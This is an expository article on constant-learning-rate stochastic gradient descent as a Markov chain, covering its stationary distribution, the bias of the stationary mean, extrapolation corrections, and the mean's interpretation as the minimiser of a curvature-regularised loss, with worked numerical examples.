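# The stationary distribution of stochastic gradient descent and its mean as a regularized solution

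## SGD with a constant learning rate as a random process

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) minimises a function by taking many small steps. Each step moves a model's parameters against the function's gradient, its vector of slopes, which the algorithm estimates from a random part of the data. Engineers train most machine-learning models with SGD or a descendant such as Adam. They choose a learning rate, which scales the steps. The parameters settle at a point if the learning rate shrinks towards zero on a suitable schedule, but if it stays constant, they usually travel towards a minimum and then keep moving around near it, because each gradient estimate has a new error.

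Under suitable conditions, the probability of finding the parameters in any region approaches a fixed value as the number of steps grows. One can calculate the mean and spread of this limiting distribution. The mean may differ from the point that minimizes the function, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the difference.

### The loss, the batch gradient and the noise

Suppose a model has a vector θ of adjustable parameters and a training set of N examples. Example n contributes a loss ℓ_n(θ), which is large where the model fits that example badly. The training loss is the average

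L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ_n(θ),

and a minimiser θ* is a point where L is lowest. Computing the full gradient ∇L takes a pass through all N examples. SGD instead picks B of them at random, the batch, and averages only their gradients. This batch gradient is right on average: its expectation over random batches is ∇L(θ). Its error in any one step is the gradient noise ε, and the covariance matrix C of the noise records how large the error tends to be in each direction and how the errors in different directions vary together. If θ_k denotes the parameter vector after k steps (the iterate) and η the learning rate, the update is

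θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η(∇L(θ_k) + ε_{k+1}).

Estimating a mean is one of the simplest examples. Let the data be numbers x_1, …, x_N, with loss ℓ_n(θ) = ½(θ − x_n)². The full gradient is θ minus the data mean, and the batch gradient is θ minus the batch mean, so the noise is the difference between the two means. If the numbers have variance s², the noise has variance s²/B for batches of size B.

For models of any size, the covariance of the batch gradient is also the covariance of single-example gradients divided by B. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add a factor of 1 − B/N for batches of distinct examples from a dataset of size N. This factor is zero when the batch is the whole dataset, because the gradient then has no sampling noise.

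In the example of the mean, the noise has the same variance at every θ. In most models the variance changes with θ, because the gradients of individual examples differ more at some parameter values than at others. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) nevertheless treats the noise covariance C as constant, since a small learning rate keeps the iterates in a small region around a minimum. Much of the theory depends on this approximation.

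Some papers define L differently. Babichev and Bach (2018), in *Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent for Probabilistic Modeling*, take L to be the expected loss on unseen data and run SGD through the examples only once, so each step uses a new one. The update has the same form, but θ* is then the best parameter vector for the whole population, not the training set.

### The iterates as a Markov chain

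The parameters θ_{k+1} depend only on θ_k and the new batch, not on earlier parameter values. A random sequence with this property is a Markov chain. The same transition rule applies at every step because η and the way of picking batches do not change with k.

This assumes that SGD picks each batch independently of the earlier ones. Most training code instead shuffles the dataset, works through all of it (one epoch), then shuffles again, so an example that has been used cannot return until the next epoch. Emmanouilidis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Vidal (2026), in *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size*, therefore study only the iterates at the ends of epochs, which form a Markov chain. When neighbouring examples in a data stream resemble each other, the iterate alone may not be Markov, so *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) tracks the iterate together with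 the noise state.

A probability distribution π over parameters is stationary if one more SGD step leaves it unchanged. For example, if the parameters of a million independent runs follow π, the individual runs keep moving with each step, but a histogram of their positions looks the same.

A stationary distribution may not exist or be unique, and a run from an arbitrary start may not approach it. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2018) proves that the chain converges exponentially fast from any start to a unique stationary distribution if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the learning rate is small enough. A loss is strongly convex if its curvature is at least some positive constant μ in every direction and at every point, so it has a single minimiser. The proof also assumes a condition on the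 individual gradients, which holds, for instance, when each example's loss is convex and smooth. *Convergence and concentration properties of constant step-size SGD through Markov chains* (Merad and Gaïffas, 2023) proves convergence in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This theorem requires noise with a continuous component, which a finite dataset does not produce because it has only finitely many batches.

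The loss of a neural network is not strongly convex, and neither theorem covers it.

### One parameter and a quadratic loss

One parameter and a quadratic loss are enough to see where the spread comes from. Let L(θ) = hθ²/2 with h > 0. The minimiser is 0, the gradient is hθ, and h is the curvature, the one-dimensional version of the Hessian matrix of second derivatives. Let the noise ξ_k have mean zero and variance σ², independently from step to step. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, work through the same case with Gaussian noise. The update becomes

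θ_{k+1} = (1 − ηh)θ_k − ηξ_{k+1}.

Each step multiplies the old position by 1 − ηh and adds a fresh random kick. Applying the rule k times gives

θ_k = (1 − ηh)^k θ_0 − η Σ_{j=1..k} (1 − ηh)^{k−j} ξ_j.

The starting point θ_0 survives only in the first term, which dies out exactly when 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, that is, when 0 < ηh < 2. The sum has mean zero, so the mean of θ_k is (1 − ηh)^k θ_0 and tends to 0, the minimiser. For the spread, let v_k be the variance of θ_k. The new kick is independent of the old position, so the two variances add:

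v_{k+1} = (1 − ηh)² v_k + η²σ².

In the stationary distribution the variance is the same before and after the step. Setting both sides to v gives v(1 − (1 − ηh)²) = η²σ², and since the bracket equals ηh(2 − ηh),

v = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh)).

With h = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.1, the stationary variance is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, and the standard deviation is about 0.23. The influence of the starting point shrinks by 10% a step, so a tenth of it is left after 22 steps. If the loss is flatter, with h = 0.001, and σ and η are unchanged, the standard deviation rises to about 7. The influence of the starting point then shrinks by only 0.01% a step and takes about 23,000 steps to fall to a tenth.

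The average loss, hv/2 = ησ²/(2(2 − ηh)), is 0.026 for the steep case and 0.025 for the flat one, even though the parameter wanders thirty times as far in the flat case. The iterate strays far along a flat direction because doing so raises the loss only slightly. In many dimensions, the same calculation gives an equation for the stationary covariance matrix Σ. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) states it as Σ = (I − ηH)Σ(I − ηH)ᵀ + η²C, where H is the Hessian. For comparable noise, the flat directions again have the larger variance.

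When ηh is small, v is close to ησ²/(2h), so the spread grows with the square root of the learning rate. Seo (2026) explains this scaling in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD*. Roughly 1/η past steps still matter at any moment, and each contributes a random displacement of order η. The sum of independent displacements grows with the square root of their number, so the total is of order √(1/η) · η = √η. Halving the learning rate in the steep example cuts the standard deviation from 0.23 to 0.16. If a single example's gradient has variance s² and the batch size is B, then σ² = s²/B and the stationary variance is about ηs²/(2hB), so doubling the learning rate and the batch size together leaves it nearly unchanged.

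SGD has no stationary distribution at either end of the range 0 < ηh < 2. At ηh = 2, each step flips the sign of θ without shrinking it, and the variance grows without limit. At h = 0, where the loss is flat, the iterate performs a random walk with variance kη²σ² after k steps.

If the noise is Gaussian, the stationary distribution is Gaussian, but the formulas for the mean and variance do not need that assumption. For example, let h = 1 and η = ½, and let the noise be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Starting from 0, the iterate is at ±½ after one step, at ±¼ or ±¾ after two, and on a grid of 2^k evenly spaced points after k. The limit is the uniform distribution between −1 and 1, whose variance of 1/3 matches the formula. The continuity condition of Merad and Gaïffas rules out cases like this. The iterate has only finitely many possible values at each step, and the uniform distribution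 gives them probability zero, so the total variation distance between the two distributions stays at its maximum of 1. The iterate's distribution does converge to the uniform one when distance is measured by how far probability must be moved to turn one into the other.

The exact convergence rate, a factor of 1 − ηh per step, is specific to the quadratic loss. For strongly convex losses in general, Merad and Gaïffas report that the available worst-case bounds on convergence in total variation guarantee an improvement of order (ημ)³ per step. With η = 0.1 and μ = 1, that is about 0.001 per step, compared with 0.1 for the quadratic. Under additional conditions, they recover a rate close to 1 − ημ.

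### Three averages

"The average of SGD" can refer to three quantities that are often confused. The average over runs is the mean of the parameters at the same step k across many independent runs. The time average is the mean of the iterates over all K steps of one run. The stationary mean θ̄ is the mean of the stationary distribution, so it doesn't depend on a particular run or step.

If the steep example (h = 1, η = 0.1, σ = 1) starts at θ_0 = 10, the average over runs at step 50 is 10 × 0.9^50, or about 0.05, which is close enough to the stationary mean of 0 for most purposes. The time average over the first 50 iterates of a single run is about 2, apart from noise, because it includes the early iterates, which are still far from 0. Their contribution to an average over K iterates shrinks only like 1/K, so it is still 0.1 after 1,000 steps. In practice, the remedy is to leave the early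 part of the run out of the average.

The time average also has a random error, since it comes from a single run. For the quadratic, once K is much larger than 1/(ηh), its variance is close to σ²/(h²K), which does not depend on the learning rate. With h = 1 and K = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.03, against 0.23 for a single iterate. Successive iterates are correlated, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent draws from the stationary distribution. It takes (2 − ηh)/(ηh) steps to gain the equivalent of one independent draw, which is 19 steps for h = 1 and about 20,000 for h = 0.001. A run of 10,000 steps is therefore long for h = 1 but gives less than one independent draw for h = 0.001. A model with many parameters can have both kinds of direction, so a single run can be close to stationary in some directions and far from it in others.

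The average over runs agrees with the stationary mean once the influence of the starting points has faded. The time average of a single run converges to the same mean when an ergodic theorem applies, and Babichev and Bach use such a theorem to show that the averaged iterate tends to θ̄ with a squared error of order 1/K. Both results require the chain to have one stationary distribution that every run can reach in the time available. If the loss has two valleys separated by a high ridge, a run may stay in the valley it entered for a very long time. Its time average then describes only that valley, while the average over runs mixes the two and may fall on the ridge, where runs spend almost no time.

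### Constant and decaying learning rates

The older theory avoided the wandering by letting the learning rate decay. *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) gives a way to find the point at which an unknown increasing function takes a prescribed value, when the function can be observed only with random error. Minimising a loss is the case where the function is the gradient and the value is zero. The step sizes fall like 1/n. Their sum is infinite, so the iterate can cover any distance to the solution, but the sum of their squares is finite, which limits the total noise. The iterate therefore converges in probability to the solution. Robbins and Monro called the sequence of iterates a "(nonstationary) Markov chain", since its transition rule changes at every step.

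When SGD estimates a mean with a learning rate of 1/k at step k, θ_k is the plain average of all the batch means so far, and its variance falls like 1/k. With a constant η, θ_k is a weighted average in which the weight of old batches shrinks toward zero, so the variance levels off at a positive value. But the influence of the starting point vanishes quickly and there is only one number to tune, which Emmanouilidis and colleagues list among the reasons constant rates are popular. Hu and colleagues describe decay as standard in the pretraining of large language models, whereas developers of large diffusion models, which generate images, commonly keep the rate constant and evaluate a moving average of the parameters. Hu and colleagues' own experiments use AdamW, a relative of SGD, so the formulas above apply to them only by analogy.

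### Regularization and the readings of the mean

Regularization means changing a fitting problem so that it favours simpler or smaller solutions, usually to keep the model from fitting accidents of the data. Ridge regression is the textbook case. Ordinary linear regression picks the weights w that minimise the squared error ‖y − Xw‖², where X holds the inputs and y the outputs. Ridge regression minimises

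‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

for some λ > 0, so that large weights cost something. It accepts a biased answer in return for one that varies less from sample to sample. Its effect on a single parameter with loss ½h(θ − θ*)² and penalty ½λθ² is to move the minimiser from θ* to θ*·h/(h + λ). With λ = 0.1 a steep direction (h = 1) keeps 91% of θ*, and a flat one (h = 0.001) keeps 1%.

The penalty in this formula is explicit. Implicit regularization is a preference for some solutions that comes from the training algorithm rather than from a term in the loss. SGD on a quadratic loss has this preference if it stops early. If it starts at 0 with η = 0.1 and stops after 100 steps, the average over runs has covered 1% of the distance to θ* in the flat direction and practically all of it in the steep one, much as in ridge regression with λ = 0.1. This effect fades as the chain approaches stationarity and is absent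 from the stationary mean θ̄, which for a quadratic loss is θ* at every learning rate for which the chain converges. Any regularization in the stationary mean must therefore come from the loss not being quadratic, which in general shifts θ̄ away from θ* by an amount of order η.

Dieuleveut and colleagues treat that displacement as a bias to correct, while others regard the displaced mean as a regularized solution that is useful in itself. Mandt and colleagues use the stationary distribution as an approximate Bayesian posterior, a distribution over the parameter values that are plausible given the data, with the mean as its centre. Critics of all these interpretations doubt that neural network training reaches a stationary distribution.

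## The mean as a biased estimate of the minimiser

Statisticians and optimization researchers usually run SGD to find θ\*. They average the iterates to reduce random fluctuations and judge the average by its distance from θ\*. Part of that distance is random and shrinks as the run gets longer. The rest is the gap between θ̄ and θ\*, a systematic error, or bias, that remains however long the run. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2020), in *Bridging the Gap Between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculate the size of this bias for strongly convex losses and show how to cancel most of it.

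### Two runs that share their noise

Their theorems draw on the following assumptions:

- L is strongly convex, with curvature at least μ > 0.
- L has five derivatives, and the second to the fifth are bounded. Call the largest curvature M.
- The noise in each step is independent of the noise in earlier steps and has mean zero at every θ.
- For any θ and θ′, the noisy gradients g computed from the same example satisfy M⟨g(θ) − g(θ′), θ − θ′⟩ ≥ ‖g(θ) − g(θ′)‖². This holds if each example's loss is convex with curvature at most M. The noise at θ\* also has finite moments, up to an order that depends on the theorem.
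- The noise covariance C(θ) changes smoothly with θ.

Least-squares regression with bounded data meets these conditions if the inputs vary in every direction. Logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, meets them only with an added penalty or with the parameters confined to a bounded region, because its loss flattens out far from the origin.

The proof that a unique stationary distribution exists compares two runs of SGD. They start at different points θ and θ′, but they use the same learning rate and see the same example at every step. Let D be the squared distance between them before a step and D⁺ the squared distance after it. Expanding the square gives

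E[D⁺] = D − 2η⟨∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′), θ − θ′⟩ + η² E‖g(θ) − g(θ′)‖².

By the condition on individual gradients, the last term is at most η²M times the same inner product. By strong convexity, the inner product is at least μD. So for any η below 2/M,

E[D⁺] ≤ (1 − 2ημ(1 − ηM/2)) D.

The factor in front of D is less than 1, so the two runs approach each other geometrically. On a one-dimensional quadratic with curvature h, μ and M both equal h and the factor is (1 − ηh)², which is the exact rate.

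If the second run starts from the first run's distribution after one step, its distribution after k steps is the first run's distribution after k + 1 steps. The distance between these two distributions shrinks geometrically in k, so the distributions of the first run converge to a limit. This limit is stationary because another step leaves it unchanged, and it does not depend on the starting point because the distance between any two runs' distributions shrinks to zero. The theorem also covers batches drawn from a finite dataset, because it uses a distance based on how far probability must move instead of total variation.

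Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the same pair of runs under a weaker condition on the gradients. The size of g(θ) − g(θ′) needs to be at most proportional to ‖θ − θ′‖ only on average, and the noise may have infinite variance. If the root-mean-square difference is at most L₂‖θ − θ′‖, the runs contract in mean square for η < 2μ/L₂². For linear regression with one standard normal input, this limit is 2/3. The curvature is 1, so noise of a fixed size would allow learning rates up to 2, but the noise in regression grows with the distance from θ\*. At learning rates of 2/3 and above, the iterates have no stationary distribution with finite variance.

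The strong convexity assumption is harder to drop. Li and colleagues point out that if the inner product ⟨∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′), θ − θ′⟩ is zero or negative for some θ and θ′, the expected distance between two runs at those points does not shrink at any learning rate. Every loss with two separate minima has such pairs.

### The average gradient is zero

Suppose θ_k follows the stationary distribution. Then θ_{k+1} follows it too, and both have mean θ̄. Taking the expectation of the SGD update removes the noise and leaves

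θ̄ = θ̄ − η E[∇L(θ)], and therefore E[∇L(θ)] = 0,

where the expectation is over the stationary distribution. This is exact at every learning rate for which the stationary mean exists, and the noise may depend on θ in any way.

If L is quadratic, its gradient is H(θ − θ\*), so the average gradient is H(θ̄ − θ\*). Since this average is zero and H is invertible, θ̄ = θ\*. For any other loss, the average of the gradient generally differs from the gradient at the average, so this argument fails.

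For example, suppose the data are counts x drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and SGD fits a Poisson model with mean e^θ. The loss on one count is e^θ − xθ, so the expected loss is L(θ) = e^θ − θ, which is minimised at θ\* = 0. The gradient from one count is e^θ − x, and its noise has variance 1 at every θ. At stationarity the average gradient, E[e^θ] − 1, is zero, so E[e^θ] = 1 whatever the learning rate. Because e^θ is convex, e^θ̄ is less than E[e^θ], so the mean θ̄ is below the minimiser.

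The mean lies to the left of the minimiser because the loss is steeper on the right. The slope is 0.65 at θ = 0.5 and −0.39 at θ = −0.5, so SGD returns faster from the right and spends more of its time on the left.

### The size and direction of the shift

To find out how large the shift is, expand the gradient around θ\* to second order:

∇L(θ) ≈ H(θ − θ\*) + ½ ∇³L(θ\*)[(θ − θ\*)(θ − θ\*)ᵀ].

Here ∇³L(θ\*) is the array of third derivatives, which measures how the curvature changes from place to place. Applied to a matrix S, it gives a vector whose l-th entry is the sum over i and j of S_ij ∂³L/∂θ_i∂θ_j∂θ_l. Averaged over the stationary distribution, the left side is zero, the first term on the right becomes H(θ̄ − θ\*), and the matrix in the second becomes Σ, up to a difference of order η². Solving for the shift gives

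θ̄ − θ\* ≈ −½ H⁻¹ ∇³L(θ\*)[Σ], with HΣ + ΣH ≈ ηC.

The equation for Σ is the small-η version of the covariance equation for a quadratic loss. In one dimension, with curvature h, third derivative t and noise variance C, it gives Σ ≈ ηC/(2h), and the mean shifts from the minimiser by −ηtC/(4h²). For the loss e^θ − θ, with h = t = C = 1, the shift is about −η/4, or −0.025 at η = 0.1. Keeping the terms in η² and η³ gives −0.026.

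Theorem 4 of Dieuleveut and colleagues states this formula without the factor −½, as does their 2018 preprint. In the example, the printed formula gives a mean of +0.05, which is twice the correct size and has the wrong sign. The average of e^θ would then be at least 1.05, but it has to be 1. The journal's proof of the theorem includes the factor, so the omission is a misprint. Sheshukova, Naumov and colleagues (2024) include −½ in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, and Keslin and Wu (2026) have the same factor in their formula in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD*.

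The example also violates two of the assumptions, because the curvature e^θ has neither a positive lower bound nor an upper bound. This hardly affects the numbers, because at η = 0.1 the iterate has a standard deviation of 0.23, so it almost always stays within ±1, where the curvature lies between 0.37 and 2.7.

With several parameters, noise in one can shift the mean of another. For example, suppose L(u, w) = ½u² + ½e^u w², with noise of variance 1 in the gradient for w and none in the gradient for u. The gradient for u is u + ½e^u w², and its average over the stationary distribution is zero, so the mean of u is −½E[e^u w²], which is about −η/4. The curvature along w is e^u, so fluctuations in w push u towards values where this curvature is lower. The shift can also be interpreted as the effect of a penalty on curvature, as the next section discusses.

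A single iterate is typically a distance of order √η from θ\*, while the mean is only a distance of order η away. In the counting example at η = 0.1, those distances are 0.23 and 0.026. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter halves the first and divides the second by about four. Because the loss is flat at its minimum, the excess loss is of order η at a single iterate and of order η² at the mean.

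The next term in the expansion of the gradient contains the average of (θ − θ\*)³. When η is small, the stationary distribution is close to a symmetric Gaussian, so the positive and negative cubes largely cancel. Dieuleveut and colleagues use this to show that the error in the formula for the shift is of order η². An earlier result had an error of order η^{3/2}, which is the size one would expect the average to have without the cancellation, since a typical distance from θ\* is √η.

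### How long a run takes to show the bias

The formula describes an infinitely long run. For a run of K steps, let m_K be the average of its iterates. Under suitable conditions, the distribution of √K(m_K − θ̄) approaches a Gaussian with mean zero, so the random error falls like 1/√K. Li and colleagues prove this central limit theorem for any fixed starting point, which is how people run SGD in practice, not only for runs that start in the stationary distribution.

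Dieuleveut and colleagues also account for the starting point. The expected value of m_K differs from θ̄ by a term of order 1/K plus a remainder that decays exponentially in K. For least squares, the 1/K term is H⁻¹(θ_0 − θ\*)/(ηK), so a larger learning rate makes the effect of the starting point fade sooner. For other losses, a larger learning rate also increases the bias of θ̄.

In the counting example, the random error of m_K has a standard deviation of about 1/√K, which falls below the size of the bias, 0.026, once K exceeds about 1,450. After 10,000 steps, the usual 95% confidence interval extends 0.02 to either side of the average. The average is centred on −0.026, so the interval contains θ\* in only about a quarter of runs.

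Whether this bias matters depends on the application. Dieuleveut and colleagues note that in machine learning, predictions within 0.1% of the best possible are often good enough. They propose corrections for problems that need more precision or have many parameters.

### Combining runs at two learning rates

The leading part of the bias is proportional to η. If Δ is the constant of proportionality, then

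θ̄(η) = θ\* + ηΔ + O(η²) and θ̄(2η) = θ\* + 2ηΔ + O(η²),

so 2θ̄(η) − θ̄(2η) = θ\* + O(η²). In other words, one runs SGD at two learning rates, averages each run, draws a straight line through the two averages and reads off its value at η = 0. Numerical analysts call this Richardson–Romberg extrapolation and use it to sharpen approximate integrals. It does not require knowing Δ, so nobody has to compute H, C or a third derivative.

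In the counting example, the stationary means are −0.0263 at η = 0.1 and −0.0553 at η = 0.2. The extrapolated value is 2 × (−0.0263) + 0.0553, or about 0.003, which is roughly a ninth of the bias at η = 0.1. Extrapolation requires a second run, and the larger learning rate must also be stable, which halves the range of usable η.

Dieuleveut and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression with ten million simulated observations, in 4 and 12 dimensions. They ran SGD at the learning rates 1/R² and 1/(2R²), where R bounds the size of the inputs. The excess loss of each run fell and then levelled off. Halving the learning rate lowered the final level by a factor of about 2 for single iterates and about 4 for averaged ones, as expected for errors of order η and η². The extrapolated estimate levelled off much lower. Early in the run, it also beat SGD with a learning rate decaying like 1/√k,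 because the effect of the starting point fades faster at a constant rate. An online version of Newton's method also did very well, but it has no convergence guarantee.

They also combined three runs, at η, 2η and 4η, with weights 8/3, −2 and 1/3, which cancels the η and η² terms. This estimate did not level off within the experiment. On Covertype, a real dataset with 581,012 observations and 54 input variables, the two-run extrapolation again did better than a constant learning rate alone, and the decaying rates were particularly slow.

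### Averaging predictions instead of parameters

The counting example suggests a different correction. The average of θ differs from θ\*, but the average of the model's predicted count, e^θ, is exactly e^(θ\*). One can therefore average the predictions instead of the parameters, as Babichev and Bach propose.

For a single unknown θ the idea is of little use, because the average of the data gives the answer directly. It becomes useful when the prediction depends on an input x. In the models that Babichev and Bach study, a vector of features Φ(x) describes the input, the score is s = θᵀΦ(x), and the prediction is a′(s) for a fixed function a. For Poisson regression a′(s) = e^s. For logistic regression a′(s) is the probability 1/(1 + e^{−s}). The gradient from one example with outcome y is (a′(s) − y)Φ(x). Let p̄(x) be the prediction averaged over the stationary distribution and p(x) the true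 mean outcome for input x. Since the average gradient is zero,

E[(p̄(x) − p(x)) Φ(x)] = 0,

with the expectation over inputs. The error of the averaged prediction is thus uncorrelated with every feature. That does not make it zero, since d features give only d equations. But if the features are rich enough to represent any reasonable function, as in some kernel methods, the only error that satisfies all the equations is zero, and the averaged predictions converge to the best possible ones at a constant learning rate. The averaged parameters keep their bias even then.

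With a limited number of features, both kinds of averaging have an excess loss of order η² if the model is correct. If it is not, the loss from averaging predictions differs from that of the best single θ by an amount of order η, and can be higher or lower. It can be lower because an average of many logistic curves is usually not itself a logistic curve, so it can fit patterns that no single θ can.

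Babichev and Bach found both outcomes in simulations with two inputs and a linear score. When the true score was sin x₁ + sin x₂, averaged predictions did better than the best linear model, and a larger learning rate improved them further. When it was x₁³ + x₂³, averaging predictions was no better than averaging parameters. This is probably because averaging over a spread of parameters pulls the predicted probabilities towards ½, most strongly at large inputs, where the score varies most with the parameters. This pull suits the sine, which levels off, but not the cube, which keeps growing.

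The experiments also used two real datasets, Covertype and MiniBooNE. MiniBooNE has 130,064 observations from a particle physics experiment and 50 input variables. Averaged predictions had the lower loss on held-out data, especially with kernel features.

The obvious implementation takes a lot of memory and computation because it stores every iterate and evaluates all of them on each new input. In their experiments, Babichev and Bach instead start from the prediction at the averaged parameters and add a correction, ½Φ(x)ᵀΣΦ(x) · a‴(s), where s is the score at the averaged parameters. This requires only the average and the covariance of the iterates.

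### Error bounds and expansions from 2024 to 2026

The early results describe the bias for small η and the random error for large K, but in practice one has a fixed number of steps and has to choose a learning rate for it. Sheshukova and colleagues bound the total error for a run that discards its first n iterates and averages the next n. With or without extrapolation, the largest term falls like n^{−1/2}, with the smallest constant that any method can achieve, so the methods differ in the next term. For plain averaging, this consists of the bias, of order η, and a term of order 1/(n√η). The best compromise is η = n^{−2/3}, which makes both of order n^{−2/3}. Extrapolation reduces the bias to order η^{3/2}, under weaker assumptions than those of Dieuleveut and colleagues. This permits a larger learning rate, η = n^{−1/2}, and reduces the next term to order n^{−3/4}, the best known for methods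 that use only gradients. For n = 10,000, the next term falls from about 0.002 to 0.001, ignoring constants.

Their numerical check uses L(θ) = θ² + cos θ with Gaussian noise and 320 parallel runs for each n. After subtracting the leading noise term, they found that the squared error fell like n^{−3/2}, as the bound predicts. But the loss and the noise are both symmetric about the minimum at 0, so the stationary distribution is too, and its mean is exactly θ\* at every learning rate. The experiment confirms how the random terms shrink, but with no bias present, it cannot test whether extrapolation removes bias.

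Dieuleveut and colleagues allowed the two runs to use either the same data or independent data. Sheshukova and colleagues recommend the same data, because the leading noise term is then identical in both runs, and doubling it in one and subtracting it in the other leaves it unchanged. If the runs are independent, the variances add, giving 2² + 1 = 5 times the variance of one run. Keslin and Wu prove this factor of five for the limiting covariance, and prove that with shared data the covariance is no larger than for one run. By the same arithmetic, combining three independent runs with weights 8/3, −2 and 1/3 would give about eleven times the variance of one run.

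Keslin and Wu also show why averaging a single run from its first step cannot remove both the bias and the effect of the starting point. When they multiply the error of the average by √n, so that its random part keeps a constant size, the bias is of order √n·η and the effect of the starting point is of order 1/(√n·η). Any learning rate that makes one vanish therefore makes the other grow, and if √n·η tends to a constant, both remain in the limit. Discarding early iterates avoids this problem, because the effect of the starting point then decays exponentially and η can be small, for example n^{−a} with a between ½ and 1. Extrapolation also avoids it, by cancelling the main bias. This allows η to be large enough, with a between ⅓ and ½, that the effect of the starting point vanishes without discarding any iterates.

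Li and colleagues carry the expansion of the bias one term further, to θ̄ − θ\* = ηΔ₁ + η²Δ₂ plus a remainder of order η^{5/2}. This justifies combining the averages from three learning rates, with weights that cancel the first two terms. They build confidence intervals around the extrapolated average, estimating its variance while SGD runs. In simulated linear and logistic regression with 500 repetitions, coverage approached the intended level as the runs got longer.

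Strictly, these intervals are for the extrapolated stationary mean, not for θ\*, so the remaining bias would still show in a long enough run. The random error falls like n^{−1/2} and reaches the size of a bias of order η^{5/2} when n is of order η^{−5}. At η = 0.025, a learning rate from their experiments, that is about 100 million steps, ignoring constants. For a plain average, whose bias is of order η, it is 1,600 steps.

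## The mean as the minimiser of a regularized loss

For a strongly convex loss L, the stationary mean θ̄ minimises the loss averaged over the random displacements that SGD produces. At small learning rates, this averaged loss is close to L plus a penalty on curvature. The gap between θ̄ and θ\*, the minimiser of L, is therefore an error only if the goal is to find θ\*. Statisticians accept a similar gap in ridge regression because they prefer the regularized loss that it minimises.

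### The smoothed loss

Suppose θ follows the stationary distribution, and write θ = θ̄ + ζ, where ζ is the random displacement from the mean. Now keep the distribution of ζ fixed, move its centre to an arbitrary point m, and average the loss there:

S(m) = E[L(m + ζ)].

The gradient of this smoothed loss at m is E[∇L(m + ζ)]. At m = θ̄ it equals E[∇L(θ)], the average gradient under the stationary distribution, which is zero. So θ̄ is a critical point of S. If L is strongly convex, S is also strongly convex because it is an average of shifted copies of L, so θ̄ is its only minimiser.

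This result is exact, as is the zero average gradient it relies on. In the counting example, L(θ) = e^θ − θ, so the smoothed loss is S(m) = e^m E[e^ζ] − m, which is minimised at m = −ln E[e^ζ]. The condition E[e^θ] = 1 gives the same value for θ̄.

### A penalty on curvature

When the displacements are small, a second-order expansion shows how S differs from L:

L(m + ζ) ≈ L(m) + ζᵀ∇L(m) + ½ ζᵀ∇²L(m)ζ.

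The linear term averages to zero and the quadratic term averages to ½ tr(Σ∇²L(m)), where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. So θ̄ approximately minimises

L(θ) + ½ tr(Σ∇²L(θ)), with Σ held fixed.

The added term is large where the loss curves sharply in the directions where SGD spreads out. Setting the gradient of this penalized loss to zero and expanding around θ\* gives the same shift, −½H⁻¹∇³L(θ\*)[Σ], as the theory of bias.

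In the counting example at η = 0.1, the variance is about η/2 = 0.05 and the curvature is e^θ. The penalty is 0.025e^θ, so the penalized loss is 1.025e^θ − θ. Its minimiser is −ln 1.025, or about −0.0247, while the true stationary mean is −0.0263. Most of the difference comes from approximating the variance as η/2. Using ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)) = 0.0526 instead gives a minimiser of −0.0260.

The same calculation explains the shift in the two-parameter loss ½u² + ½e^u w² with noise only in the gradient for w. The variance of w is about η/2 and the curvature along w is e^u, so near w = 0 the penalized loss is ½u² + (η/4)e^u. This is smallest at u ≈ −η/4, which matches the mean of u.

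Holding Σ fixed is essential. If the variance in the counting example were recomputed at every θ from the local curvature e^θ, it would be η/(2e^θ). The penalty would then be ½ · η/(2e^θ) · e^θ = η/4 at every θ, and a constant penalty does not move the minimiser. The same cancellation occurs in many dimensions, where HΣ + ΣH ≈ ηC implies ½ tr(ΣH) ≈ η tr(C)/4. The penalty at the minimum therefore depends on the noise and not on the curvature, but its slope, with Σ fixed, depends on how the curvature changes.

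The penalty is also the amount by which wandering raises the training loss. Applying the expansion at m = θ̄ gives

E[L(θ)] − L(θ̄) ≈ ½ tr(Σ∇²L(θ̄)).

In the counting example, the lowest possible loss is 1. The average loss of the iterates is 1.0263, while the loss at their mean is 1.0003, which is 0.026 lower.

For some models the penalty is simpler. In linear regression with errors of variance s² that are independent of the inputs, and batches of size B, the noise covariance at the minimiser is C = (s²/B)H. Then Σ = (ηs²/(2B))I, so the spread is equal in all directions. If a non-quadratic loss has this noise structure near its minimum, the penalty is (ηs²/(4B)) tr ∇²L(θ), a multiple of the trace of the Hessian. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) describes minibatch SGD in similar terms in its introduction. Over short periods SGD reaches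 a quasi-stationary distribution, the spread it settles into around a reference point long before it leaves the region. Over longer periods it follows the gradient averaged over that distribution, and this averaging penalizes the trace of the Hessian.

Unlike a ridge penalty, a penalty on curvature need not shrink the parameters. Suppose a model with one parameter predicts a yes-or-no outcome with probability 1/(1 + e^{−θ}), and 90% of the outcomes are yes. The loss is smallest at θ = ln 9, or about 2.20. The curvature is largest at θ = 0, where the predicted probability is 50%, and falls as that probability approaches 0 or 1, so the penalty pushes θ away from zero. With single-example gradients and η = 0.1, the mean shifts to about 2.22. The prediction at the mean rises from 90% to 90.2%, whereas a ridge penalty would have lowered it.

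### Smoothing by the noise of one step

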